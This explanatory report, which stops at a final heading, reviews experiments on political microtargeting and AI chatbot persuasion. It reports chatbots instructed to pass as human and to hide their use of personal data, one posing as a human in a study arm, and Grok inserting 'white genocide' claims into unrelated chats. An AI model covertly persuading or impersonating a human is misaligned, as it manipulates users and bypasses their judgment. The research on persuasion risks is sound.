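# Can personalized AI conversation persuade voters where political microtargeting had weak effects?

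## What microtargeting, personalization and conversation each mean

Political microtargeting means using data about a voter, such as party, age or personality, to choose which message that voter sees. It became a public worry in the 2010s, although experiments have mostly found that it persuades slightly better than sending everyone the single best message. Experiments in which people discuss politics with an AI chatbot have found much larger shifts in opinion. Many people attribute the difference to personalization, by which they mean that the chatbot fits its arguments to the individual. Testing that explanation requires separating the different things that are called personalization.

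### Where the worry came from

Campaigns have long matched their appeals to their audiences. *Persuasive Political Targeting* (Druckman, 2023) traces the practice back to 1828, when Andrew Jackson's party workers went through Ohio to find out who his supporters were. In 1948 Harry Truman sent observers ahead of his campaign train to learn what troubled people in each town. The data campaigns use changed in this century. *Political Campaigns and Big Data* (Nickerson and Rogers, 2014) describes databases from which analysts predict how likely each citizen is to vote, to support a candidate, and to change that support after a particular contact from the campaign. Campaigns' use of these predictions rose sharply after 2004. Nickerson and Rogers add that the most valuable data came from citizens' own actions and what they told campaigns, not from the consumer records that made headlines.

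Cambridge Analytica, a London firm that worked for Donald Trump's side in 2016, sold a version of microtargeting based on personality. Fox 5 NY's *Can big data analysis swing a political election?* recounts a lecture that year in which the firm's chief executive, Alexander Nix, said that personality drives how people vote and that his firm could predict the personality of every adult in the United States. Part of the data came from a Facebook app built by an academic, Aleksandr Kogan. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, reported in *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (2018) that up to about 320,000 people took the app's personality test. Facebook at the time also let apps collect data about users' friends, so the app gathered data on as many as 87 million people, who were not told that a political firm would use it.

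The regulator's closing letter to Parliament, *ICO investigation into use of personal information and political influence* (2020), makes the firm look much more ordinary. Kogan had passed on data about some 30 million US voters. The firm's analysts worked mostly with free, widely used software, and some of its own staff doubted the predictions. The regulator suspected that the data had played a part in the 2016 presidential campaign but could not establish which data was used in which campaign. The affair was therefore good evidence of a privacy breach but very poor evidence that anyone's vote had changed. Jacobs-Harukawa observes in *Does Microtargeting Work?* that much of the legal and ethical debate assumed the method worked, while many political scientists doubted it.

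Chatbots revived the argument. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) warned that generative AI could make a "manipulation machine" that targets each person's vulnerabilities without a human writing the messages. AI could also now reach voters through assistants they already use. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) use the episode to illustrate a common fear that a company could quietly steer what millions of users believe. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported that by October 2026 some campaigns were trying out AI text conversations with voters, mostly to hear from them and sometimes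 to persuade them.

### One voter, three techniques

Carol, an invented voter, is 58, owns a small hair salon in Ohio, is a registered Republican and goes to church most weeks. A campaign wants her to support a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to every adult. She opposes it because she expects to draw Social Security in a few years and fears the new payment would replace it, a reason that appears in no database.

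The campaign might start by choosing among five finished advertisements. A statistical model predicts from Carol's record that the one about small businesses will move her most, so the campaign shows her that one. This is microtargeting in the strict sense, in which the campaign selects an existing message rather than writing one for her. Jacobs-Harukawa built a small working version during the 2020 presidential election. He showed 1,500 people one of five real anti-Biden advertisements at random, and trained a model on their reactions and on nine facts about each of them, such as age, income and party. He then showed another 900 people the advertisement that the model predicted would work best on each of them. "Targeting" can also mean just deciding whom to contact, as when a party reminds its likely supporters to vote. Druckman excludes that meaning because it would make almost all campaigning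 count as targeted. His definition requires a match between some feature of the person and the message, its source or its setting.

A language model lets the campaign write a new message instead. Given Carol's profile, it might produce a text about salon owners, thrift and the charity of churches. The University of Oxford (2024), announcing research by Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts, describes two example readers: a 28-year-old liberal, non-religious woman with a degree, and a 61-year-old religious, conservative man who left education after high school. Each would get a very different text. Profile personalization means giving the persuader facts about a person so that it can adapt its case. Carol's text is still a static message, so it cannot respond to her. Her worry about Social Security is not in her profile, so the text will address it only by luck.

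In a conversation, the chatbot can ask Carol what she thinks. She types that she is counting on Social Security, and the next reply explains what the proposal would do to it. The chatbot needs no data about her in advance. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a similar exchange. A participant objected that cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants would take resources from residents who had contributed to the community. The chatbot replied that many of these students had grown up there and that their families often paid local taxes. When the participant then raised the students' legal status, the chatbot replied that few legal routes were open to them. Both exchanges show tailoring to stated reasons, which means answering the particular reasons a person gives, whoever that person is. It depends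 on interactivity, meaning that each side can respond to what the other has just said, and it can happen with or without a profile.

### How a persuasion experiment works

A conversation persuaded Carol if she would have thought differently without it. Nobody can observe her both ways, so experimenters compare groups. They randomly assign people either to talk with the persuasive chatbot or to join a control group, which gets no persuasion or something irrelevant. Chen and colleagues showed their control group a video on an unrelated topic. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in party, age, stubbornness and everything else, including things that no one measured. If people chose their own group, those who chose to argue with a chatbot might have been more open to persuasion from the start. Jacobs-Harukawa lacked the resources to randomize between his untargeted and targeted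 groups, so he put the first people to arrive in the untargeted group and the later ones in the targeted group. His comparison is valid only if the two waves were alike, and his checks found no sign that they differed.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used a typical design. UK adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for two to ten turns with a chatbot instructed to argue for a set position, and then rated their agreement again. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final opinion between the treated group and the control group. Suppose both groups start at 40, the treated group ends at 50 and the control group ends at 43. The effect is 7 points, not 10, because the control group also moved 3 points, perhaps just from answering the same question twice. The first rating makes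 the estimate more precise and identifies the people who, like Carol, disagreed at the outset.

A follow-up survey some weeks later measures how much of the effect lasts, but some participants don't answer it. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, 3,412 of the 5,198 participants answered again after five weeks. If the chatbot had irritated some participants into dropping out, measuring only those who remained would make its effect look more durable than it was. Researchers therefore check whether dropout rates differ between the groups.

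How a study measures persuasion also matters. Chen and colleagues criticize OpenAI for judging the political persuasiveness of its o1 model mainly by how persuasive raters thought the texts were. Earlier research has found that such ratings rarely track actual changes of opinion.

Most of the chatbot studies are survey experiments, in which paid participants see a message or hold a conversation because the study requires it. A field experiment studies people in ordinary use or in a real campaign, where they may ignore attempts to persuade them.

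### Two comparisons

Experimenters can also compare two kinds of persuasion, but what they can conclude depends on how the two differ. Suppose that a chatbot given Carol's profile persuades people like her more than a standard advertisement does. The chatbot had personal data and could also answer back, so the result wouldn't show which of the two mattered. The possible combinations fit in a small grid.

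| | No data about Carol | Data about Carol |
|---|---|---|
| **Static message** | The advertisement that everyone sees | An advertisement picked for her, or a text written from her profile |
| **Conversation** | A chatbot that has only what she types | A chatbot that has her profile before she types anything |

Each column compares conversation with a static message, and each row compares personalized with unpersonalized persuasion. The popular explanation of the chatbot results assumes that most of the gain comes from personalization, which only experiments that change one thing at a time can test. Hackenburg and colleagues made both comparisons within one research programme.

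Still, neither comparison fully isolates what it tests. The static message was 200 words long, while the conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so participants who had a conversation also spent more time on the issue and could encounter more arguments. The simplest form of personalization gave the chatbot each person's initial rating and written explanation of it. That explanation is more a stated reason than profile data, and an unpersonalized chatbot could have learned it by asking.

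The measured benefit of microtargeting depends on the baseline. A targeted advertisement may beat a randomly chosen one because it suits the individual, or because the targeting model shows the stronger advertisements more often. Jacobs-Harukawa separates these two sources of gain and points out that a campaign needs little personal data for the second, since it can find its best advertisement with focus groups and show that one to everybody. A fair test therefore compares microtargeting with the best single message.

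### Why the units do not match

Some studies report effects in percentage points on a 0 to 100 agreement scale, and others in percentage points of vote share. A point on the agreement scale is a small change in how strongly the average person agrees, while a point of vote share is one voter in a hundred. Someone could move from 20 to 35 on the agreement scale and still vote no, while someone who moved from 49 to 51 might switch sides. Other studies use the standard deviation, the typical spread of opinion in the sample, to compare results from different scales.

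The same persuasive effect can be fairly reported with very different figures. In a study by Velez and colleagues, a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points on a five-point scale. That scale is four points from end to end, so the shift was about 12 percent of its length and could be reported as 12 points. The researchers also treated one of their three questions, on a payment of $1,500 a month, as a ballot proposal and counted supporters as yes votes. By that measure, the same conversation raised support by 21 percentage points.

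Converting effects to standard deviations does not make them fully comparable, because the standard deviation depends on who is in the sample. The figures from Velez and colleagues imply a standard deviation of roughly 1.4 points on the five-point scale, so a movement of 0.49 points is about 0.35 standard deviations. In a sample with a standard deviation of 1 point, the same movement would be 0.49 standard deviations. Relative gains can mislead too, because an increase in effect from 8 points to 10 is a 25 percent improvement but only 2 more points of opinion change.

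### From an experiment to an electorate

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, asks why large effects in studies have left no visible trace in real politics. Part of the answer may be that a survey experiment guarantees the conversation. Chen and colleagues build on the political scientist John Zaller's point that a voter must first receive a message and only then can accept it. If one also allows for fading, the effect of persuasion on a whole population is roughly:

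*change in a population = reach × effect among those reached × share of the effect that lasts*

Reach is the share of the population that receives the message or holds the conversation. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, support for the tuition policy rose by about 13 percentage points immediately after the persuasion, and about 5 points, or 38 percent of the effect, remained at the follow-up. If 2 percent of an electorate held such a conversation, the lasting change across the electorate would be 0.02 × 13 × 0.38, or about a tenth of a percentage point. An advertisement that moved its viewers by only half a point, reached 60 percent of the electorate and faded at the same rate would produce about the same lasting change.

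The middle term of the formula is the easiest to get wrong. It has to be the effect on the people reached, under the conditions in which they received the message, so a figure from paid participants who had agreed to talk may be too high. Velez and colleagues note that people who bring up politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, whose views tend to be the hardest to change. The formula also gives the gain for only one side, and some of that gain cancels out if the opposing campaign does the same thing.

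### Persuasion and manipulation

A large effect is not in itself a sign of manipulation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes persuasion as changing people's minds with reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as bypassing that process by deceiving them. Influence that bypasses a person's judgment without a false statement can reasonably count as manipulation too.

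Suppose the chatbot tells Carol that the proposal leaves Social Security alone. If that is true and she can check it, the chatbot has given her a reason, however much her opinion changes. If the chatbot made it up, it has tried to manipulate her, even if her opinion doesn't change. If it plays on her fear of a poor old age instead of answering her question, it is trying to bypass her judgment, even if every sentence is accurate. Covert persuasion, in which a chatbot slips arguments into conversations about other things, is harder to classify, because each argument may be sound but the user does not know that the chatbot is trying to persuade them.

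Opinion scores alone are not enough to tell these cases apart. In one arm of their first experiment, Chen and colleagues deceived participants by having the chatbot pose as a human, and it moved opinion as much as the same chatbot introduced as an AI. Judging manipulation requires reading the conversations, checking their claims, and finding out whether participants knew the chatbot's purpose. The use of personal data needs the same scrutiny. A profile that adds very little to the average effect could still help a persuader find a fear to exploit, and taking someone's data without consent wrongs that person whether or not any opinion changes.

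## Targeted political advertising: how much did targeting add?

Targeting can only improve on the effect that political advertisements already have, and in elections between candidates that effect is small. A campaign can improve its advertising without any personal data by testing several advertisements and showing everyone the most persuasive one. Microtargeting is worthwhile only if it works better than this simpler method.

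### What one advertisement does

*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments run during the 2016 presidential campaign, covering 49 campaign advertisements and 34,000 people. In each of 29 weeks, the researchers randomly assigned a representative sample of Americans to watch current campaign advertisements or, as a control, a car insurance advertisement. On average, a campaign advertisement moved intended votes by 0.7 percentage points in the direction its makers wanted, too little to distinguish from zero even with this many participants. Candidate ratings moved by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, a detectable but tiny effect.

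*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) used far more data. It analyzed 146 survey experiments that Swayable, a testing company, ran for Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns in 2018 and 2020, with 617 video advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. The paper included every experiment on candidate advertisements in the company's archive, so campaigns could not leave out advertisements that failed. Respondents rated how likely they were to vote for a candidate, and the researchers rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 100. The average advertisement moved that score by 2.3 points in 2018, 1.2 points in the down-ballot races of 2020 and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race.

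Those respondents had just watched the advertisement because a survey asked them to. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 49 field experiments on real campaigns' mail, phone calls, doorstep visits and advertising. In the two months before a general election, the average effect on votes was about zero. Kalla and Broockman's best guess was that a campaign persuades 1 in 800 of the voters it contacts, and their most optimistic reading of the earlier studies was 1 in 175. They had few experiments on television or online advertisements, but later field tests of digital campaigns gave similar results. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) found that advertisements shown more than 1.1 million times had a very small effect on Democratic vote share, and Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) concluded that even large digital campaigns in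 presidential elections probably have modest effects on turnout.

Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that party labels settle most people's choice, and that by the autumn voters have already heard the arguments that matter to them. Campaigns on ballot measures, which carry no party label, gained about 3 percentage points of the vote among the people they contacted. Advertising about policies may therefore be more persuasive than advertising about candidates, and targeting may help it more.

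Some advertisements work better than others, but it is hard to predict which ones will. Hewitt and colleagues estimated that the standard deviation of the advertisements' true effects was about half the average effect, so advertisements 50 percent better or worse than average are not unusual. Research assistants coded features that academics and consultants believe matter, such as a negative tone, an ordinary person as the speaker or an appeal to anger. The researchers had 39 chances to find a feature that consistently predicted success across elections, and found one. "Pushy" advertisements did better in both sets of 2020 races, but only at changing how much people liked the candidates, not how they meant to vote.

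Campaigns therefore have to test their advertisements. If the effects of advertisements follow a bell curve with the 2020 presidential race's average of 0.8 points and standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best of five will on average be 1.16 standard deviations better than a typical one. A campaign that could identify the best one perfectly would raise its effect from 0.8 to about 1.15 points, or by more than 40 percent, without knowing anything about individual voters. Simulations by Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a typical Senate campaign should spend 10 to 13 percent of its media budget on such tests.

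### When matching helps

Personal data is useful only if different people respond best to different advertisements. Suppose a campaign for a universal basic income has three advertisements, one each about poverty, small businesses and automation, and an audience split equally between Democrats and Republicans. The table gives each advertisement's effect in points on a 0 to 100 agreement scale, under two assumptions about the audience.

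| Advertisement | Same ranking: Democrats | Same ranking: Republicans | Different rankings: Democrats | Different rankings: Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty | 6 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Small business | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Automation | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

If both parties rank the advertisements alike, the poverty advertisement is the best choice for everyone, and it moves the whole audience by 4.5 points on average. A perfect targeting model would also send it to everyone, so targeting adds nothing, even though Democrats are twice as easy to persuade as Republicans. A randomly chosen advertisement would average 3 points, so a study that compared targeting only with random choice would report a 50 percent advantage, none of which came from matching messages to people.

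If the rankings differ, the poverty advertisement is still the best single choice, with an average of 4 points. Targeting now sends Republicans such as Carol, the salon owner, the small-business advertisement instead, and the average rises to 5. The rule behind both cases is:

*gain from targeting = average effect when each group sees its own best message − average effect of the best single message*

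This is the most that targeting could gain, because it assumes that the campaign knows which advertisement works best on each person. If the model mixed up the two leading advertisements for 20 percent of people, the average would fall from 5 to 4.5 points, erasing half the gain. At 40 percent, targeting would do no better than showing everyone the poverty advertisement.

### A test against the best single message

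Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) made this comparison with real people in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*. *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* (MIT News) describes a first phase with more than 23,000 participants in online survey experiments in 2022. Each participant in the treatment groups watched one video, which either supported the US Citizenship Act of 2021, an immigration bill backed by President Biden, or opposed a universal basic income. The control group received only basic information about one of the policies. The researchers assigned the videos at random, so they could estimate how well each one worked on different kinds of people. They then trained a machine learning model on the results to predict the best video for a person based on characteristics such as party, age and moral values.

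In the second phase, the researchers recruited more than 5,000 new people and randomly assigned them to a control group or one of three strategies. One group saw videos picked at random, another saw the video that had done best overall in the first phase, and the third saw videos that the model chose for them using one to four personal characteristics. Testing on new people was essential because a model that searches through many combinations of video and voter will find some that look excellent only by chance. Testing on the same people would therefore make targeting look better than it is.

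Targeting on a single characteristic, such as party, was about 70 percent more persuasive than showing everyone the best single video. If that video shifted agreement by 2 points, targeting would add another 1.4. Because the comparison was with the best video, the advantage did not come just from avoiding bad ones. But the 70 percent figure is an average across two policies with very different results. On immigration, targeted videos were more than twice as persuasive as the best single one, according to *Political micro targeting peril or fizzer*, a summary of the study by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. On basic income, targeting had little advantage.

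An advantage that large requires groups to differ strongly in which messages persuade them. In the example of the three advertisements, it could arise if a poverty advertisement moved Democrats by 6 points and Republicans not at all, while a small-business advertisement moved Republicans by 4 points and Democrats by 1. Showing everyone the poverty advertisement, the best single choice, would then move voters by an average of 3 points. Targeting would move them by an average of 5, an advantage of 67 percent. Immigration divides the parties sharply, which could explain the large advantage there, but two policies are too few to establish this.

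Using more characteristics brought no further gain, which is the result most relevant to fears about personal data. One possible reason is that too few people shared each combination of characteristics to estimate how they responded. Suppose 1,000 people watch one video, and their opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points on a 0 to 100 scale. Chance alone will typically put their average off by about 1 point. If a model divides them into three equal groups by party, the typical error in each group grows to 1.6 points. If it also divides them by gender, four age bands and two moral outlooks, it has 48 groups of about 21 people, with a typical error of 6.6 points in each. Models can reduce this error by sharing information between similar groups, but differences of a point or two will still be hard to detect.

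The other possible reason is that once a campaign knows someone's party, the rest of the profile does little to help predict which video will work. Tappin and colleagues could not rule out either explanation, and a campaign with much more data might do better only if the first is correct. Such data is hard to get in politics. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that a company selling widgets on Facebook learns who bought them and can keep improving its targeting, whereas a campaign rarely gets reliable information about whether an advertisement changed someone's attitude or vote.

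In the second study, a campaign that wanted to move opinion to the left could choose which issue to raise with each person, as well as which video to show. Tappin and colleagues found no evidence that raising different issues with different people worked better than showing everyone the same well-tested video. Targeting did clearly beat a campaign that neither tested nor targeted its messages, as Gilbert + Tobin also report. This is another example of the "same ranking" case, in which nearly all of the benefit comes from testing the advertisements.

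Targeting by party can work well on the right issue. Campaigns can send one video to Democrats and another to Republicans, often using public information. The more detailed profiling that people feared after Cambridge Analytica did not work any better.

### How differently do voters respond?

Many political scientists doubted microtargeting because different kinds of voters seemed to respond to advertisements in much the same way. If that is generally true, targeting can add little. Coppock and colleagues found little difference in how Democrats, Republicans and independents responded, or between residents of battleground states and everyone else. They concluded that campaigns should think carefully before paying to tailor advertisements to particular audiences.

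The evidence that the advertisements had uniform effects is weaker than it first appeared. Researchers tested whether effects on vote choice varied across combinations of advertisement and group, and originally reported a p-value of 0.96, meaning that if the effects were uniform, chance would nearly always produce at least as much variation as they saw. *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* corrects that figure to 0.0961, which is still above the usual 0.05 threshold for declaring a difference. The same test did find differences in effects on candidate ratings, with a p-value of 0.0002. The estimated standard deviation of the effects on vote choice was about 2 percentage points, which is nearly three times the average effect but small compared with what Cambridge Analytica promised.

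Variation of this kind helps a campaign target its advertisements only if different advertisements work best on different groups. Some of the variation may instead come from advertisements that work better on everyone, and some from groups that are easier to persuade with any advertisement. In the clearest match that Coppock and colleagues found, pro-Democratic advertisements raised Democrats' ratings of the target candidate by about 0.11 points on the five-point scale, while pro-Republican ones did not move Democrats in the intended direction. Hillary Clinton's campaign could not have used this match to target Republicans, because that would have meant showing them advertisements for Donald Trump.

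Hewitt and colleagues found broadly similar results among men and women and across parties, except that independents were somewhat easier to persuade. LSE Impact Blog's *Nano-targeting or mass appeal* (2025) reports a study in which finely targeted climate messages were not a uniquely powerful way to persuade, and broad appeals also shifted attitudes. This was despite disagreement about which sectors should change and which policies should change them, which ought to make targeting more useful. The best counterexample is immigration in the study by Tappin and colleagues. Different groups therefore often respond similarly, but not always, and a campaign has to test its own messages to find out.

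The experiment by Jacobs-Harukawa, sometimes read as evidence that detailed targeting works, showed people anti-Biden advertisements in 2020. Advertisements chosen by his model raised dislike of Biden by 8.7 percentage points more than random ones among 586 voters aligned with neither party, but the difference was negligible among partisans. A comparison of percentages among 586 people has a margin of error of roughly 8 points in either direction, so the true advantage could be very small. He also had no group that saw only the best single advertisement, so the experiment did not test whether targeting works better than showing everyone that advertisement.

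Campaigns seem to gain more from choosing whom to approach than from choosing what to say. Working America, a canvassing organization, ran early field experiments to find persuadable voters and then concentrated on them. *What campaigns need to know about the difficulty of persuading* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) reports that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than choosing voters by polls, experience and intuition. This is targeting in the broader sense that Druckman excludes. The method works only in some elections, and only for organizations that can afford large experiments.

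### Matching on personality

Neither Coppock and colleagues nor Hewitt and colleagues measured personality, so their results leave open whether Cambridge Analytica had found the right kind of data. Tappin and colleagues learned from people's reactions which type of advertisement worked on which type of person. Personality targeting instead starts from a psychological theory about who will respond to what, as Jacobs-Harukawa points out, so its matches will be wrong if the theory is wrong.

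The best-known evidence for targeting by personality comes from Matz and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion*. In three field experiments that reached more than 3.5 million people, they used Facebook likes to identify audiences high or low in extraversion or openness to experience, and showed them advertisements for consumer products. Advertisements that matched the audience's personality drew up to 40 percent more clicks and up to 50 percent more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalized ones.

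These were real purchases by ordinary users, which a survey cannot observe. But the products were not political, and buying an inexpensive product is a much smaller step than changing one's vote. Comparison with a mismatched advertisement also exaggerates the benefit of targeting, since no sensible advertiser would choose to show extraverts the version written for introverts. Few people click on any advertisement, so even a large percentage increase adds few clicks. If 3 in 1,000 users clicked on the mismatched version, 40 percent more would be 4.2 in 1,000.

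A more serious problem is that Facebook, not chance, decided which users within each audience saw each advertisement. The advertiser picks the audience, but Facebook's software then tries to show each advertisement to the people most likely to respond to it. Suppose half of an extraverted audience clicks on 2 percent of all advertisements and the other half on 1 percent, whatever the advertisements contain. If the frequent clickers make up 80 percent of the people who see the matched advertisement but only 40 percent of those who see the mismatched one, the click rates will be 1.8 percent and 1.4 percent. The matched advertisement's click rate is 29 percent higher, even though no one in the audience is more likely to click on it than on the mismatched one.

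Advertisers cannot avoid this problem by using the platforms' own tools for comparing two advertisements, known as A-B tests. Braun (2024), in *New paper on using A-B tests for academic research*, explains that platforms still steer the advertisements to different users according to their content, so an advertisement's effect cannot be separated from the effect of who saw it. The percentages reported by Matz and colleagues are therefore not reliable estimates of how much personality matching adds. Matching may still have worked in their experiments, and the bias could even have made its effect look smaller than it was.

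Survey experiments avoid this problem because the researchers assign the advertisements themselves. In four studies, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky found that people rated political advertisements as slightly more persuasive when the style fitted their personality. Their paper, *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, includes a simulation in which matched advertisements persuade 2,490 more people per 100,000 than typical mismatched ones. The simulation counts people as persuaded if they rate the advertisement above the midpoint of a five-point persuasiveness scale, so the figure does not measure votes.

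Members of the same team later tested a possible defense. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025), Carrella, Simchon and colleagues showed some participants a pop-up warning that an advertisement might be targeted at their personality. The matched advertisements kept an advantage even with the warning. They call the persuasive benefits of microtargeting "well-established", but the experiments on actual opinion change don't support a claim that strong.

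All these experiments chose from a limited set of advertisements, so even the best match was made for many people. A language model can write a new message for each person, but *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* found no advantage for correctly tailored messages over the best untailored one.

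## Tailored messages written by language models

If targeting added little because campaigns had too few messages to choose from, a language model should solve the problem by writing more of them. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts tested this in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*.

### A new argument for every reader

Hackenburg and Margetts built a web application that surveyed people and immediately wrote messages for them. Participants reported ten facts about themselves: age, gender, ethnicity, education, religion, occupation, location, party, ideology and political engagement. The application inserted some of these facts into a prompt for GPT-4, then the best public language model, which wrote an argument of about 200 words. They instructed GPT-4 to tailor its arguments, tone and style to the person without revealing that it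 had any information about them, and to pass as a human.

The 8,587 participants were Americans from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and they leaned liberal. The application randomly assigned each of them one of four topics, which were digital privacy, sanctions on China, support for NATO and renewable energy. It also randomly divided them into four groups. About 64 percent read an argument based on one to nine true facts about them, 16 percent read one that GPT-4 wrote without any personal data, 10 percent read one tailored to a false profile, and the last 10 percent, the control group, read nothing. Comparing the true and false profiles could show whether tailoring helped because the message fit the reader or for another reason, such as more vivid writing.

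Everyone then answered five questions about the position the argument supported. The table shows how much each kind of argument raised agreement relative to the control group, in percentage points.

| Topic | True profile | No profile | False profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 11.9 | 4.2 |
| NATO | 5.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
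| Weighted average | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

GPT-4's arguments were persuasive on every topic except renewable energy, which most people already supported. But tailoring them to the reader did not make them more persuasive. On China and NATO, the tailored arguments did significantly worse than the untailored ones. They did slightly better on privacy, but chance could explain the difference, and arguments tailored to the wrong person did equally well.

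On average, tailored arguments were 1.4 points less persuasive than untailored ones (p = 0.226), which implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 3.6 points worse to 0.9 points better. The experiment therefore makes a large average benefit on these topics unlikely, but it doesn't prove that tailoring backfires.

More data did not clearly help either. Each extra fact added an estimated 0.13 points, too little to distinguish from zero. Even if that estimate were right, arguments based on nine facts would still have been less persuasive on average than those based on none.

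The paper calls its untailored arguments "best messages", but GPT-4 wrote them to persuade "a person", and nobody had tested them against alternatives. In the experiment by Tappin and colleagues, by contrast, the best single video had beaten the others in an earlier phase. A campaign could have tested dozens of GPT-4's untailored arguments and kept the most persuasive one, which would have been even harder for the tailored ones to beat.

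### Why a profile might not help

Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations. The strongest case for a policy may be the same for almost everyone, so adapting it to the reader would only replace good arguments with weaker ones. GPT-4 may also have represented the beliefs of particular groups inaccurately. Or it may have captured the typical view in each group but not the variety within it, partly because of how companies train chatbots on human ratings of their answers. A message for Carol, the salon owner, would then address a stereotypical churchgoing Republican, and she might find it off-putting.

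*Who Gets Which Message?* (2026), an audit of messages that language models wrote for particular ages and genders, gives examples of such stereotyping. One message appealed to women over 65 to support clean energy on behalf of their children and grandchildren. Another, promoting the energy industry to women aged 18 to 24, promised to boost their careers.

The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, although they lead to different predictions. A model with a better understanding of people would correct false beliefs and stereotypes, but it would gain little from a profile if the same argument is best for nearly everyone.

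### Gains from matching personality

Two other papers published in 2024 reported more success. Both matched messages mainly to psychological traits and relied heavily on people's opinions of the messages.

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, studied openness to experience, a personality trait that includes seeking out new experiences. They used software to score how well the wording of ten real Facebook advertisements would suit open people, and asked participants to rate the advertisements' persuasiveness from 1 to 5. They also had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite advertisements in two versions, one for people high in openness and one for people low in it. New participants, about 800 for each model, saw a randomly chosen version of each of ten advertisements.

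With the real advertisements, each additional standard deviation of mismatch between reader and text lowered the rating by 0.07 or 0.08 points. The drop was 0.03 points with ChatGPT's versions and 0.01 with GPT-3's, which could have been chance. The real advertisements may have differed in subject as well as style, whereas ChatGPT's two versions made the same case in different words. If so, ChatGPT's 0.03 is a better guide to what a campaign could gain by rewording its own message. These participants didn't see an untailored version, so although the results show that well-matched advertisements were rated higher than poorly matched ones, they don't show whether tailoring is better than no tailoring.

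*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven small studies with 1,788 people in total. The researchers gave the language model short prompts, such as a request for an iPhone advertisement for "someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". In one study of 471 people, those who were one standard deviation more extraverted had a 0.29 standard deviation stronger preference for the extraverted advertisement over the introverted one. The equivalent figure for openness was 0.16, and matching on agreeableness had no effect. Across all seven studies, matching had a statistically significant benefit in 20 of 33 tests.

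In one of the political studies, participants imagined five politicians calling for climate action, each appealing to a different moral value, and divided 100 points among the speeches according to how persuasive they were. People who cared more about fairness, loyalty or authority gave more points to the speech that appealed to that value, but there was no clear pattern of this kind for care or purity. In a stricter study, each person read only one speech. Matching the speech to the person's values still improved its rating by 0.23 standard deviations, but had no detectable effect on how much people said they would donate to the politician.

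Only the last study compared personalized messages with generic ones. Matz and colleagues invited back 297 people whose personalities they had already measured, and ChatGPT wrote advertisements tailored to each person's most distinctive trait. People who first saw a personalized advertisement for a weekend in Rome said they would pay $117 more for the trip than those who first saw a generic one. For Nike sneakers, the difference could have been due to chance. The clearest evidence that personalized messages work better than a good generic one is therefore about how much people said they would pay for one holiday.

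In the NATO results, arguments written for the right profile were 4.7 points more persuasive than those written for the wrong one, but 2.8 points less persuasive than generic arguments. Without the generic comparison, tailoring would have looked very effective.

### Liking a message is not the same as being persuaded

Carol might rate an advertisement about salon owners as very persuasive because it describes her life well, but still oppose a basic income. She could also prefer one of two advertisements even if neither changes her mind.

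Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky defend their use of ratings by citing a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between rated persuasiveness and people's attitudes or intentions. Ratings therefore account for only about 17 percent of the variation in those outcomes. Part of the correlation may also arise because people tend to find a message persuasive if they already agreed with it.

Ratings can also miss real effects. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, asked Americans to rate short appeals for cancer charities and let them donate some or all of a ten-cent bonus. GPT-4.5 and human writers wrote both generic appeals and appeals tailored to readers' age, gender, politics and religiosity. In the first experiment, with 658 people, tailored appeals raised no more money than generic ones. In the second, with 642 people, participants gave an average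 of 13.7 percent of the bonus in response to tailored appeals and 11.1 percent in response to generic ones, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. Yet participants rated GPT-4.5's tailored and generic appeals almost identically, at 4.93 and 4.94 on a seven-point scale.

The extra donations are only weak evidence that the model tailored its appeals well, because the figures combine appeals written by humans and by AI. The second experiment reused GPT-4.5's posts but replaced the original human writers with people who wrote for readers like themselves, which may be why the results changed. The ratings do clearly show that badly matched appeals did worse, since GPT-4.5's appeals to the wrong kind of person scored 4.55, well below its generic ones.

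### Are demographics the wrong data?

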